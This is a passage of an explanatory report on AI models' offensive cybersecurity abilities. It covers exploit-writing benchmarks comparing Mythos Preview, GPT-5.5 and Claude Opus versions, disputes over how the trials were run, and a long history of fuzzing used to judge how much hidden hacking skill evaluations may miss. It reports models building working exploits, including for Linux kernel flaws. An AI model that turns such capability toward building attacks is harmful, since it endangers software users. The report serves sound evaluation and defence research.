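| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 |

Models running in the same scaffold, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had between 4 and 157 successes, so the scaffold can't explain the difference. In a separate run with a six-hour limit, the older Opus 4.6 stopped gaining after about half an hour, at roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still adding new ones well past two hours. The gap remained when the researchers switched the defences back on and repeated the successful tasks. Mythos Preview still solved 45 of its 157, GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120, and Opus 4.6 solved none of its 15.

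The result for Opus 4.7 is a warning against taking these scores as limits. This model is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer than half as many tasks, and it used an average of only 14 of its 120 minutes. Wang and colleagues found that it often decided early on that a flaw could not be exploited and gave up. A score like that partly measures persistence. (Reminders to keep going may not be enough to fix this, since coaching did little for Opus 4.7 on ExploitBench.)

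The researchers gave each model one attempt, one set of instructions and no specialised tools for analysing vulnerabilities, and they note that changing any of these might raise the scores. They estimate that 60–70% of the flaws allow code execution, which would make about 580 of the tasks solvable. Even Mythos Preview solved just over a quarter of those in the two-hour test, so the results don't establish an upper bound for any of the models.

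### Who ran the tests

Anthropic ran the ExploitGym trials of both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. It had built Mythos Preview and had a commercial interest in showing that the model was a large advance. Wang and colleagues report that only Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file, but Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Without the file's contents, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much it helped.

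In the trials Anthropic ran, Claude was the only judge of whether an exploit used the intended flaw, while the other trials also had a judge from OpenAI. When the researchers compared the judges with human experts on 58 exploits, Claude was wrong about two, both times in the model's favour. That error rate would barely change a comparison of 157 with 15.

Accounts of who ran the ExploitBench experiments conflict as well. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and that Lee and Brumley then verified the results. Lee and Brumley write that they conducted every experiment themselves and that Anthropic only provided credits to pay for its models. This matters less for Mythos Preview's successes, which automatic checks confirmed, than for the older models' failures, since nobody had much reason to build Opus 4.6 the best possible scaffold for writing exploits.

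Independent testers have also found a difference between the models. In UK AISI's tests on a cyber range called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while no other model had ever completed it. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can exploit systems with weak security, though its ranges did not include active defenders at the time.

### Where the new ability came from

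Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and attributes the jump in its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that Anthropic trained the model to hack using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Neither source gives enough evidence to settle the question.

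How much of the skill was latent in earlier models depends partly on whether it came from general progress or targeted training. If it came from general progress, an outsider with an older model would have little hope of matching it. If it came from targeted training, a similar round of training might bring out much of it in an older model too. A simple scaffold still would not bring it out, but a well-funded group with an open-weight model could attempt the training.

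Other developers caught up quickly by building new models. OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5.6 Sol is competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many output tokens. Penligent, a security vendor, puts the scores in OpenAI's comparison at 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.2% for Mythos Preview, and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol is broadly available. So even if the model sets the limit, that limit can rise within months for anyone who can buy access to a newer model.

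A newer model does not always bring a new ability, however. The security-testing company Irregular tried GPT-5.6 Sol on current, widely used systems and reported the results of whichever scaffold worked best. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe vulnerabilities the new model found, so Irregular credits that capability to the earlier generation.

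### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, collects the public evidence on both finding and exploiting flaws. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index and fits a straight line to the progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: one to five months).

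The index combines results that different organisations obtained in different ways, so it does not hold the scaffold constant. It also depends partly on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so it does not independently confirm them. But it does help explain why observers disagreed about the size of the jump. In May 2026, for example, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 was just as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI points out that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

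Epoch AI is much less certain about finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI cites AISLE's studies and the first scan of curl, which found little, as evidence that earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

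Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in this work probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. A model that can build an exploit can also use it to check that a suspected flaw is real, which saves reviewers a lot of time. Carlini and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities, and expect that software projects that have never used such tools could find hundreds of vulnerabilities with models already on sale.

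## How fuzzing spread and what it found

Fuzzing could find software flaws with little effort long before language models existed. The basic method was published in 1990, but it remained a tool for specialists for much of the next three decades. By about 2019, Google alone had found more than 27,000 bugs with it.

### A class project in 1988

On a stormy night in the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was working from home over a telephone line. The storm added stray characters to the commands Miller typed. Such noise was normal with the modems of the time, but Miller was surprised that it crashed basic programs such as text editors, and offered the problem to a graduate class as a project. Three teams attempted it and only one succeeded, according to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter that Miller co-wrote.

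The successful students, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So, had a program called fuzz that produced random characters. They sent up to 100,000 characters at a time to each program they tested, and a script checked for the file that Unix writes after a crash. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) covered 88 standard programs on seven versions of Unix, though it included only one program on the seventh. On the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. Some of those versions were commercial products that their makers had already tested.

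*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) notes that programmers using punch cards in the 1950s already knew from experience that random input exposes errors. The Wisconsin team added a systematic count, traced the crashes to faulty code, and sorted them by cause. The largest group came from programs reading or writing outside the memory set aside for their data. One bug came from the same programming practice that had helped the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupt the internet that same autumn. Miller and colleagues warned that other bugs on their list might be security holes too.

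Reviewers disliked the paper, which had few equations and little formal theory. One suggested that Miller consider leaving computer science. *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, eventually published it in December 1990. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, recall that fuzzing was not widely adopted right away.

### Why such a crude test works

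A tester normally has to know what a program should do with each input, and writing that down takes a lot of work. Fuzzing avoids this work by using a crash oracle, under which a program fails only if it crashes or hangs. The textbook chapter points out that a compiler would pass even if it printed text unrelated to its input.

So fuzzing misses any bug that produces a wrong answer without crashing. But the same script can check both a text editor and a compiler, and it can check the results of millions of tests without human review. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* adds that a uniform test makes results comparable across programs and vendors.

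Random input also breaks assumptions that programmers don't know they are making. A programmer who writes a loop that reads text until it reaches a space will probably test it on ordinary sentences, which contain spaces. Random data sometimes contains none, so the loop reads past the end of the text into the memory that follows. *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), another chapter of the same textbook, describes this bug in a program for formatting citations.

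A crash is also a useful sign for security work, because it means the program has entered a state its author didn't plan for. Sometimes an attacker can control what happens next, but often they can't, and somebody still has to check whether they can.

### The same test, repeated until 2026

Miller's group ran its test again on newer systems in 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2020. It tested Windows programs and graphical Mac programs with random mouse and keyboard events instead of random text.

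| Study | Programs tested | Share that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Command-line programs, six Unix versions | 24.5–33.3% |
| 1995 | Command-line programs, seven commercial Unix versions | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Command-line programs from GNU and Linux | 6% and 9% |
| 2000 | Graphical programs, Windows | at least 45% |
| 2006 | Command-line programs, Mac | 7% |
| 2006 | Graphical programs, Mac | 73% (22 of 30) |
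| 2020 | Command-line programs: Linux, Mac, FreeBSD | 12%, 16%, 19% |

The three commercial systems tested in both of the earliest studies had improved by 1995 but still had failure rates of 18–23%. Some of the same bugs remained, although Miller's group had published its tools, test data and suggested fixes. The free software from GNU and Linux failed much less often. Miller, Koski and colleagues also report a limit of the method in *Fuzz Revisited*: they could not crash any of the network services they tested.

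By 2020 fuzzing was famous, and Miller and colleagues expected their old tools to find few failures. But the failure rate was 12% on Linux, up from 9% in 1995, and 16% on the Mac, up from 7% in 2006. These increases are weak evidence that the software got worse. The Linux rise, from 5 failures in 55 programs to 9 in 74, could easily be chance, and the selection of programs had changed. The stronger finding is that a method from 1988 still crashed at least one program in nine on every system. Some of the bugs responsible had been in the code for years, and regular fuzzing could have caught them much earlier.

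In the latest of these tests, published in September 2026 as *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann fuzzed current releases of ten Linux utilities and found 19 distinct failures. One was a mistake in handling negative character values, a type of error Miller's group had described in 1990. Another came from a shared-library bug the group had reported in 2022.

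Shafique and colleagues also had Claude write new versions of the same ten programs from their manuals. Those versions had only five failures. They had fewer memory errors than the human-written programs but were more prone to hanging. The comparison makes AI-written code look better than it generally is, because the researchers had AI agents audit each program for security flaws, often many times, before fuzzing began.

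### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. Most software checks the format of its input first and rejects random bytes at once, so the fuzzer keeps testing that check instead of the code behind it. Miller's group noticed this in 1995, when they found more bugs in graphical programs by sending them better-formed input.

One solution is for a specialist to describe what a valid message or file looks like, so that the fuzzer can generate data that fits the description but has strange contents. This works well, but each new format takes a lot of skilled labour, and the fuzzer only explores what the specialist thought to describe.

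Coverage-guided fuzzing gets much of the benefit without the description. A special compiler adds small markers to the program, so the fuzzer can see which parts of the code each input reaches. The procedure is then simple:

1. Start with a few sample inputs, called seeds.
2. Pick one and change it at random.
3. Run the program on the result and record any crash.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the seeds.
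5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose a program processes only files that begin with a certain four-byte marker. A random file has one chance in 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, of getting through. Now suppose the program checks the marker one byte at a time, and the fuzzer keeps any input that gets a byte further than before. If each attempt gives the next byte a random value, the fuzzer needs about 256 attempts per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total. A real fuzzer would also waste attempts changing the wrong bytes, but for a short file it would still need far fewer than 4.3 billion.

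The fuzzer in this example has no information about the file format and finds the marker one byte at a time, using feedback. If the program compared all four bytes in a single step, there would be no partial progress to keep and the advantage would disappear. Valid seed files help in such cases because they already contain the right marker. Users can also supply a list of words that the format uses.

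### Early users with computers to spare

Large companies adopted fuzzing before most other programmers did. Microsoft's rules for secure development require it wherever a product accepts data from an untrusted source. From 2008, Microsoft also ran a more sophisticated tool called SAGE, which works out mathematically what input would make a program take a new path. SAGE found about a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7, even though Microsoft usually ran it last, after other methods had found the easier bugs. Microsoft eventually ran it for more than 1,000 machine-years.

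At the same time, researchers were finding serious flaws with much simpler tools. In 2010 the security researcher Charlie Miller presented results from fuzzing four popular document programs with five lines of Python that randomly changed bytes in valid files. Two Google researchers later used similarly basic fuzzing on FFmpeg, which many browsers and media players use to decode video, leading to about a thousand fixes.

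Google also built ClusterFuzz, a system that runs fuzzers on a large pool of machines. In eight years it found more than 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser. Google had plenty of computing power and full-time security staff for testing both Chrome and FFmpeg. Most open-source projects could not afford such testing.

### AFL and the removal of the settings

Michał Zalewski, a security researcher at Google, released the coverage-guided fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) in 2013. It was not the first of its type. *Historical Notes*, a document from AFL's successor project, AFL++, that preserves Zalewski's account of the design, credits experiments from 2007, including his own earlier fuzzer, Bunny. Bunny tried to work out how each part of the input affected the program, which made it fragile. Zalewski abandoned Bunny, which needed adjustments for about every second target and did little better than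 brute force.

AFL's design reflects that failure. It had to be fast, because a clever method that is ten times as likely to find a bug in each test but runs a hundred times slower finds only a tenth as many bugs per hour. It also had to be reliable and simple. Zalewski thought only a fuzzer's author really understands its settings, so AFL gave users just three: where to put the output, how much memory to allow and how long to wait before giving up on a test.

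Despite Zalewski's doubts, Microsoft's experience with Windows 7 suggests that methods like SAGE's can be practical on real software, at least for a company with its own engineers to maintain the tool. Few others were in that position. *Registered Report* (2022), an analysis of AFL's design, says AFL succeeded partly because researchers could run it on many programs without special preparation.

American Fuzzy Lop's home page lists notable bugs in more than 150 programs and libraries, including Firefox, Internet Explorer, Safari, OpenSSL and the OpenBSD kernel. Other users found many of these bugs, since Zalewski was mainly developing the tool and did not run it on a large scale.

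To find out how much fuzzing contributed overall, Zalewski sent anonymous questionnaires to people who had publicly reported serious flaws in widely used software. About 80% had replied when SecurityWeek's *Many High-Impact Flaws Discovered Using Fuzzers* described the initial results. Respondents very commonly used fuzzers, most often AFL. None had relied on the more theoretical automated methods popular in academic research. Most of the serious flaws were found by people employed full time by software vendors to look for them, followed closely by hobbyists and bounty hunters.

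The initial results gave no percentage for fuzzing. In an earlier blog post, Zalewski had guessed that fairly simple fuzzers accounted for around 70% of recently disclosed flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. The questionnaire also covered only publicly disclosed flaws, so it is good evidence of how researchers worked but can't show what share of all flaws fuzzing can reach. Zalewski's own tool was a leading product in the field, which could have biased the survey, although the high response rate and anonymous answers make this less of a concern.

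### Heartbleed

Many memory errors don't cause a crash. A program may read past the end of its data and keep running. Tools such as AddressSanitizer check every memory access and stop the program when one goes out of bounds, which turns a silent error into a crash the fuzzer can detect. Zalewski called such tools "an untold success story of vulnerability research".

The best-known silent error is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys, while the server kept running normally. One of its discoverers was Codenomicon, a company that sold fuzzers for particular network protocols.

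A year later, the journalist Hanno Böck found Heartbleed again with two free tools, AFL and AddressSanitizer. The search took six hours of computing, according to Wheeler (2015) in *Heartbleed found with american fuzzy lop (afl) and Address Sanitizer (ASan)*. Böck already knew that the flaw existed and roughly where it was, so six hours is not an estimate of how long a search would have taken in 2013. (AISLE's tests of small models on known flaws had the same weakness.) Even Zalewski (2015) was cautious in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, calling the result an interesting anecdote and writing that a proprietary tool would deserve scrutiny in the same situation.

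Heartbleed also drew attention to how little money went into software that much of the internet relied on. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which large technology companies funded work on OpenSSL and other neglected projects.

### OSS-Fuzz and the Linux kernel

In 2016, with support from that fund, Google started OSS-Fuzz, which fuzzes open-source software continuously and free of charge. A project's developers supply the fuzz targets, short programs that pass the fuzzer's data to a particular part of their software. Google runs AFL and other fuzzers on its own computers and reports the bugs privately to the developers.

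In its first three years, OSS-Fuzz found more than 11,000 bugs in over 160 projects. By November 2024, according to Google, it had helped developers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities, or nearly four a day over eight years. The two totals count different things, since most bugs are not vulnerabilities.

Fuzzing also spread to operating-system kernels. To test a kernel, a fuzzer has to generate sequences of the requests that programs make to it, rather than a single file as it would for an image viewer. Google's syzbot does this continuously and reports the bugs it finds. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) cites an analysis of 2,269 bugs that syzbot had found in Linux and three other free operating systems. Half of the Linux bugs took developers more than 38 days to fix. The analysis covered only a sample of syzbot's bugs from one period.

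### Why it took so long

AFL appeared 23 years after the 1990 paper, and OSS-Fuzz 26 years after. Miller's tools were free and easy to run from the beginning, and his group promoted them to all the major Unix vendors, but five years later some of the same bugs were still in place. This counts against the usual explanation for the delay, which is that fuzzing spread once the tools became free and easy to use.

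The old tools rarely got past a program's format checks, and they missed errors that didn't cause a crash. Specialists could get past the checks by building a custom fuzzer, but Zalewski complained that such tools take "an awful lot of time to build", need constant maintenance and only test what their developers assumed. Coverage feedback removed much of this labour, and memory checkers caught many of the silent errors. Falling computing costs also helped, since fuzzing campaigns commonly run for days or weeks.

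Owners of good tools didn't always use them where they would have helped most, either. In 2015 Zalewski observed that companies selling advanced bug-finding software had had little visible effect on open-source code, with a few exceptions such as Codenomicon's part in finding Heartbleed. Those companies had no obvious reason to spend months testing software that nobody would pay them to test. Heartbleed changed that by embarrassing companies that relied on the code, and OSS-Fuzz then let small projects use a large company's computers.

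Most of these changes arrived within about five years, so their effects are hard to separate. But Miller's free tools failed to spread, which suggests that publishing a simple method isn't enough to get it adopted when the people responsible for the software have little reason to use it. Attackers have a more direct reason to try a new tool, so software makers' slow adoption is a poor guide to how quickly attackers would adopt one.

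### Language models write the setup

Even with free tools and computers, somebody had to write the fuzz targets. Writing them requires knowing how the software works and which parts are worth testing. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* mentions an industry report that found developers needed training to write them. A fuzzer also can't test code that no target reaches, however long it runs.

In August 2023 Google began using language models for this work. It divides the job into five steps: draft a target, correct it until it compiles, run it and repair obvious mistakes, run it for longer and investigate any crashes, and fix the vulnerabilities. Initially the model handled only the first two steps. By November 2024 it could do the first four, with a surrounding program that supplied details of the project's code and passed error messages back to it.

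The AI-written targets reached more than 370,000 lines of code in 272 projects that OSS-Fuzz had not tested before. The average gain was about 1,400 lines per project, but the gains were very uneven. In one project, the tested code went from 77 lines to 5,434. For many other projects, the early versions had failed to produce any working targets.

Google credits these targets with finding 26 new vulnerabilities. That is few compared with the 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had found in total, but the affected projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of the flaws was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for about 20 years. Google believes the existing human-written targets could never have found it. Another was in a function of the data-handling library cJSON that already had a human-written target, since a target can run a line of code without testing every condition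 under which that line might fail.

In these cases the fuzzer found the crash, and the model mainly gave it access to the right code. The results show that a 2024 model in a fairly simple scaffold could do a job that had previously limited how much software anyone fuzzed, but not whether the model could have spotted the flaws by reading the code.

CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes fuzzlab, a system that takes this further. A language model writes fuzz targets, repairs those that stop making progress, helps sort the crashes and monitors the whole process for problems. Ordinary software makes the main decisions, such as when to call the model and when to stop. CERT Polska argues that these narrow boundaries make the model reliable, and designed the system so that users can swap in a different model without changing the rest.

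Over three weeks in April and May 2026, fuzzlab tested 50 open-source projects and caused at least one crash in 38 of them. It recorded more than 100,000 crashes, of which 696 were distinct after it removed duplicates. It classed 550 of those as real bugs and 141 as false positives, most likely caused by faults in the test programs. The language model helps classify the crashes, and the software's developers have not confirmed all 550 as bugs. CERT Polska does not say how many are vulnerabilities.

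At least two of the bugs fuzzlab found were serious. One, in Oracle's VirtualBox, could have let software escape from a virtual machine into the computer running it. The other, in the web-server firewall ModSecurity, let an outsider halt a server with a single request. CERT Polska still calls fuzzlab a proof of concept. An operator starts each campaign with a single command, whereas a specialist would once have needed hours to prepare one.

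## What the fuzzing record does and does not show about AI models

Fuzzing exposed many flaws in old software, some of which had been there for 20 years. The power of the method was also latent at first. Researchers had known about it since 1990, but few people could use it well until AFL and OSS-Fuzz made it easy.

The fuzzing record is direct evidence that software contains many undiscovered flaws, and that a known method can be much more powerful than its early use suggests. It is only an analogy for how much hacking skill a trained AI model may have beyond its test results. A fuzzer has no trained skill. It follows rules that its author wrote and other programmers can read. Evaluators have to test for a language model's abilities because nobody can read them off its billions of parameters.

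When a new scaffold helps an old model find many software flaws, the model may have had more skill than its tests revealed. The software may also have contained many easy flaws that nobody had looked for, and the two explanations are easy to confuse. For example, AISLE's simple scanner found a 26-year-old flaw in FreeBSD. Every model AISLE tried could spot it, so it probably survived because few people had searched that code.

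### Cheap tests with an automatic check

Fuzzing became productive because each test cost almost nothing and a machine could recognise a success. A language model that searches for memory flaws works under similar conditions. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview several hundred times on the video software FFmpeg for roughly $10,000. They used AddressSanitizer to check the results and had not yet seen a false alarm. But they point out that no such check exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. The comparison with fuzzing is therefore weaker for logic flaws.

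A count of findings can also overstate how much was found. GitHub Security Lab ran AFL for three days on an old version of Exiv2, a program that reads and edits photo metadata. AFL saved 374 files that crashed the program, but 15 bugs caused all of these crashes, and most of the bugs took a single line of code to fix.

The fuzzing record also suggests that the number of flaws one tool finds is a poor guide to how many the next will find. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on the programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, describes an example with language models, Mozilla's search for vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. An estimate of the remaining vulnerabilities based on the earlier count would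 have been far too low. Anthropic doesn't say whether Mozilla searched equally hard both times, so the ratio doesn't measure how much better the newer model is.

### Why each further flaw costs more

A new tool's early success is also a poor guide to its later results. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used data from almost 300 open-source programs and two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, to study how many more flaws a fuzzer finds when it has more computers. They concluded that finding the same flaws twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but that finding each new flaw in the same amount of time multiplies the number of machines needed.

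The explanation starts from the formula for repeated attempts, with *p* now the probability that a random input triggers a flaw and *n* the number of inputs. The chance of finding the flaw stays close to zero while *n* is much smaller than 1/*p*, then rises quickly, and is close to one when *n* is much larger. So after *n* inputs, a fuzzer has found nearly all the flaws whose *p* is well above 1/*n* and almost none of those whose *p* is well below it.

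In an invented example, one machine tests a million inputs a day. The program contains a flaw that one input in a million triggers, another that one in two million triggers, another at one in four million, and so on, with each flaw half as likely as the one before. Every doubling of the machines then brings about one more flaw within reach:

| Machines | Additional flaws found in a day | Machines added for the latest flaw |
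|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 512 |

The 1,024 machines could repeat the first machine's day of work in about 84 seconds, but in a full day they would find only ten more flaws than it did. Running one machine for longer has the same effect as adding machines, so one machine would need 1,024 days to find those ten extra flaws.

In a larger hypothetical case from Böhme and Falk, Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, and a hundred times as many machines then find five critical ones. An attacker who wanted to find five more with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines. A defender who has already fuzzed thoroughly is therefore fairly safe even from a much richer attacker who uses the same fuzzer.

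The result holds if a few flaws are easy to trigger and a great many are extremely rare, but not if all are equally likely. The measurements fit the first pattern well, though most of them counted how much code the fuzzer reached, and the benchmark for counting vulnerabilities had only 25 known ones. Böhme and Falk also estimated how thousands of machines would perform by dividing the times recorded on single machines. This assumes that the machines would share their discoveries instantly, so real machines would do worse.

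This pattern explains why a new tool tends to produce sudden gains and then slow ones. Most of the flaws in code that nobody has fuzzed turn up with relatively little effort, and finding more then takes a great deal of it. But how hard a flaw is to find also depends on the tool. Coverage feedback, for example, made it far easier to get past format checks, and a change like that can start a new burst of discoveries. Progress can also jump without a change of tool. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL for three months on libxml2, a library for reading XML files, the amount of code it reached grew in two distinct phases, with a sudden increase that they had not expected.

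AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* similarly argues that fuzzing never found all of OpenSSL's flaws and that, across software as a whole, each new tool exposes flaws that were previously out of reach. The argument suits AISLE's business, but the company's own discoveries in OpenSSL support it.

A burst of findings from a new AI model is therefore hard to interpret, because a tool that is no better than the old one on average but misses different flaws will also find many at first. Something similar happened on a small scale in curl, where later searches kept finding flaws that earlier ones had missed. The same effect could partly explain the rise in reported vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview's release.

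Böhme and Falk studied programs that generate inputs at random, so their result may not apply to a model that reads code and learns from its failures. If a similar result does hold for models, and an evaluator doubles the number of attempts and sees little improvement, that finding applies mainly to that model in that scaffold.

### Short runs and few repeats

Even when researchers compared two fuzzers directly, they often did too little testing to tell which was better. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing and found problems with the experiments in every one. Seventeen of the papers did not report how many times each fuzzer was run, which probably means it was run only once.

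To find out whether this mattered, Klees and colleagues used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL with AFLFast, a modified version. On nm, a program for inspecting compiled code, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. But over 30 runs of each, AFL typically found about 400 and AFLFast about 1,250.

The length of a run could also change the conclusion. On the image converter gif2png, AFL had typically found no crashing inputs after 13 hours but 40 after 20 hours. In one test on nm, AFLFast was ahead after six hours but AFL was ahead after 24, and neither lead was likely to be due to chance.

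The choice of starting file also mattered, and its effect is the closest thing in fuzzing to an elicitation gap. AFLFast typically found 1,239 crashing inputs in nm when it started from an empty file, but only 24 from a valid one. On FFmpeg, AFL also did better with the empty file, but with its coverage feedback switched off, it found nothing from the empty file and about 5,000 crashing inputs from a valid one. An evaluator who gave both versions of AFL the same starting file would have badly underestimated one of them. The coaching in ExploitBench had similarly uneven effects on AI models.

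Another weakness was that many of the papers counted crashes instead of bugs. Klees and colleagues applied all of one program's later patches and found that nine fixes accounted for 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL had classed as unique.

The field was slow to act on these warnings. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published from 2018 to 2023 and found that 63% used no statistical test and 55% had at least one experiment with fewer than ten runs. They also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. One of those papers presented a fuzzer that produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL. But when Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes in three programs to their causes, the new fuzzer had found three bugs and AFL had found four.

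They also explain why three runs of each tool are too few for the usual test. If two tools are equally good, their six results can fall into 20 equally likely arrangements. In two of those, every result from one tool beats every result from the other, so this happens by chance 10% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The same arithmetic applies to some results for AI models. GPT-OSS-20b improved from none of three runs to all three on the patched FreeBSD code inside AISLE's scanner, and even that could be luck by this standard.

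### Flaws that survived years of fuzzing

Some flaws remained because fuzzers never reached the code that contained them. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that one of the company's researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media system used on many Linux computers, in December 2024, although OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzz targets, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139 targets.

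In another case, the PDF library Poppler had 16 targets and reasonable coverage. But the document viewer that used Poppler also relied on a library for an older file format, which OSS-Fuzz did not test with it. That library contained a critical flaw that let an attacker take over the user's computer with a malicious document.

GitHub blames false confidence for part of the problem. Some developers enrol a project in OSS-Fuzz and then assume it is safe, even when the fuzzing software fails to build and nothing is being tested.

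Running every line of code would not be enough either, because a calculation may fail for only one value out of billions. Fuzzers depend on speed, so they also limit the size of each input and the length of each test. One flaw in libxml2 requires an input larger than two gigabytes, while AFL's limit is about one megabyte. A flaw in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger.

The best-known bug to survive fuzzing is the 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, which had been heavily fuzzed. Carlini and colleagues trace the underlying mistake to 2003 and write that a change to the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. The flaw appears only when a video frame is split into far more pieces than any normal video would use. Coverage feedback probably does little to guide a fuzzer toward such an input, because each extra piece mostly runs the same code again. A reader of the code can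 notice that two numbers have different size limits and work out what would happen if one outgrew the other.

The flaw illustrates what fuzzing misses, but it is a poor measure of danger because Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit. The fuzzers' failure to find it also does not show that the skill was new to Mythos Preview, since an earlier language model might have found it by reading the code.

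A tool that stops finding flaws has not shown that none remain. Evaluators can apply the same caution to a model that stops solving tasks, as GPT-5.5's gains from combined scaffolds on ExploitBench illustrate. But the two situations differ in one important way. Large programs have nearly always turned out to contain more flaws, so it is reasonable to expect more in the next one. A model that fails at a task may simply lack the skill, and decades of buggy software are no reason to think otherwise. (Statisticians have ways of estimating how many flaws remain unseen, but these need assumptions of their own.)

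### Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic uses the history of fuzzing to predict who will benefit from models like Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues write that the first large-scale fuzzers did help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, as people had feared. But fuzzers also became a standard tool for defenders, especially through OSS-Fuzz. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course, though they warn that the transition "may be tumultuous".

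They give no figures for how much fuzzers helped either side. The precedent also suggests the transition could be long, since fuzzing took decades to become routine. It offers little support for Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview, because Miller's tools and AFL were free for anyone to use, including attackers.

The most serious objection is that a fuzzer stops at a crash, while a model can go on to build an exploit. Turning a flaw found by fuzzing into an attack still took skill and time, which limited how many people could do it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. In another test, the model chose 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 known ones in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for more than half. However, after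 several thousand scans, it could not turn any of the Linux flaws it had found itself into an attack from another computer, because the kernel's defences stopped it.

The ability to build exploits also makes published fixes more dangerous, because a patch reveals where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into exploits, which leaves users less time to update.

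There is little sign so far that attackers are using the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. This is only weak reassurance, because the count excludes any flaws attackers found with their own models.

Models also improve much faster than fuzzers, which developed slowly enough to give defenders a long time to deal with the flaws each generation could find. Böhme and Falk's result favours defenders when both sides use the same tool, because the easy flaws run out. If a better model arrives every few months, each one may expose a new set of easy flaws before developers have dealt with the previous set. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to think that progress will stop at Mythos Preview.

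### Whether patching can keep up

Defenders benefit from a discovery only if somebody fixes the flaw. Anthropic said that by May 2026 developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to open-source projects. It explained that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches, but acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details.

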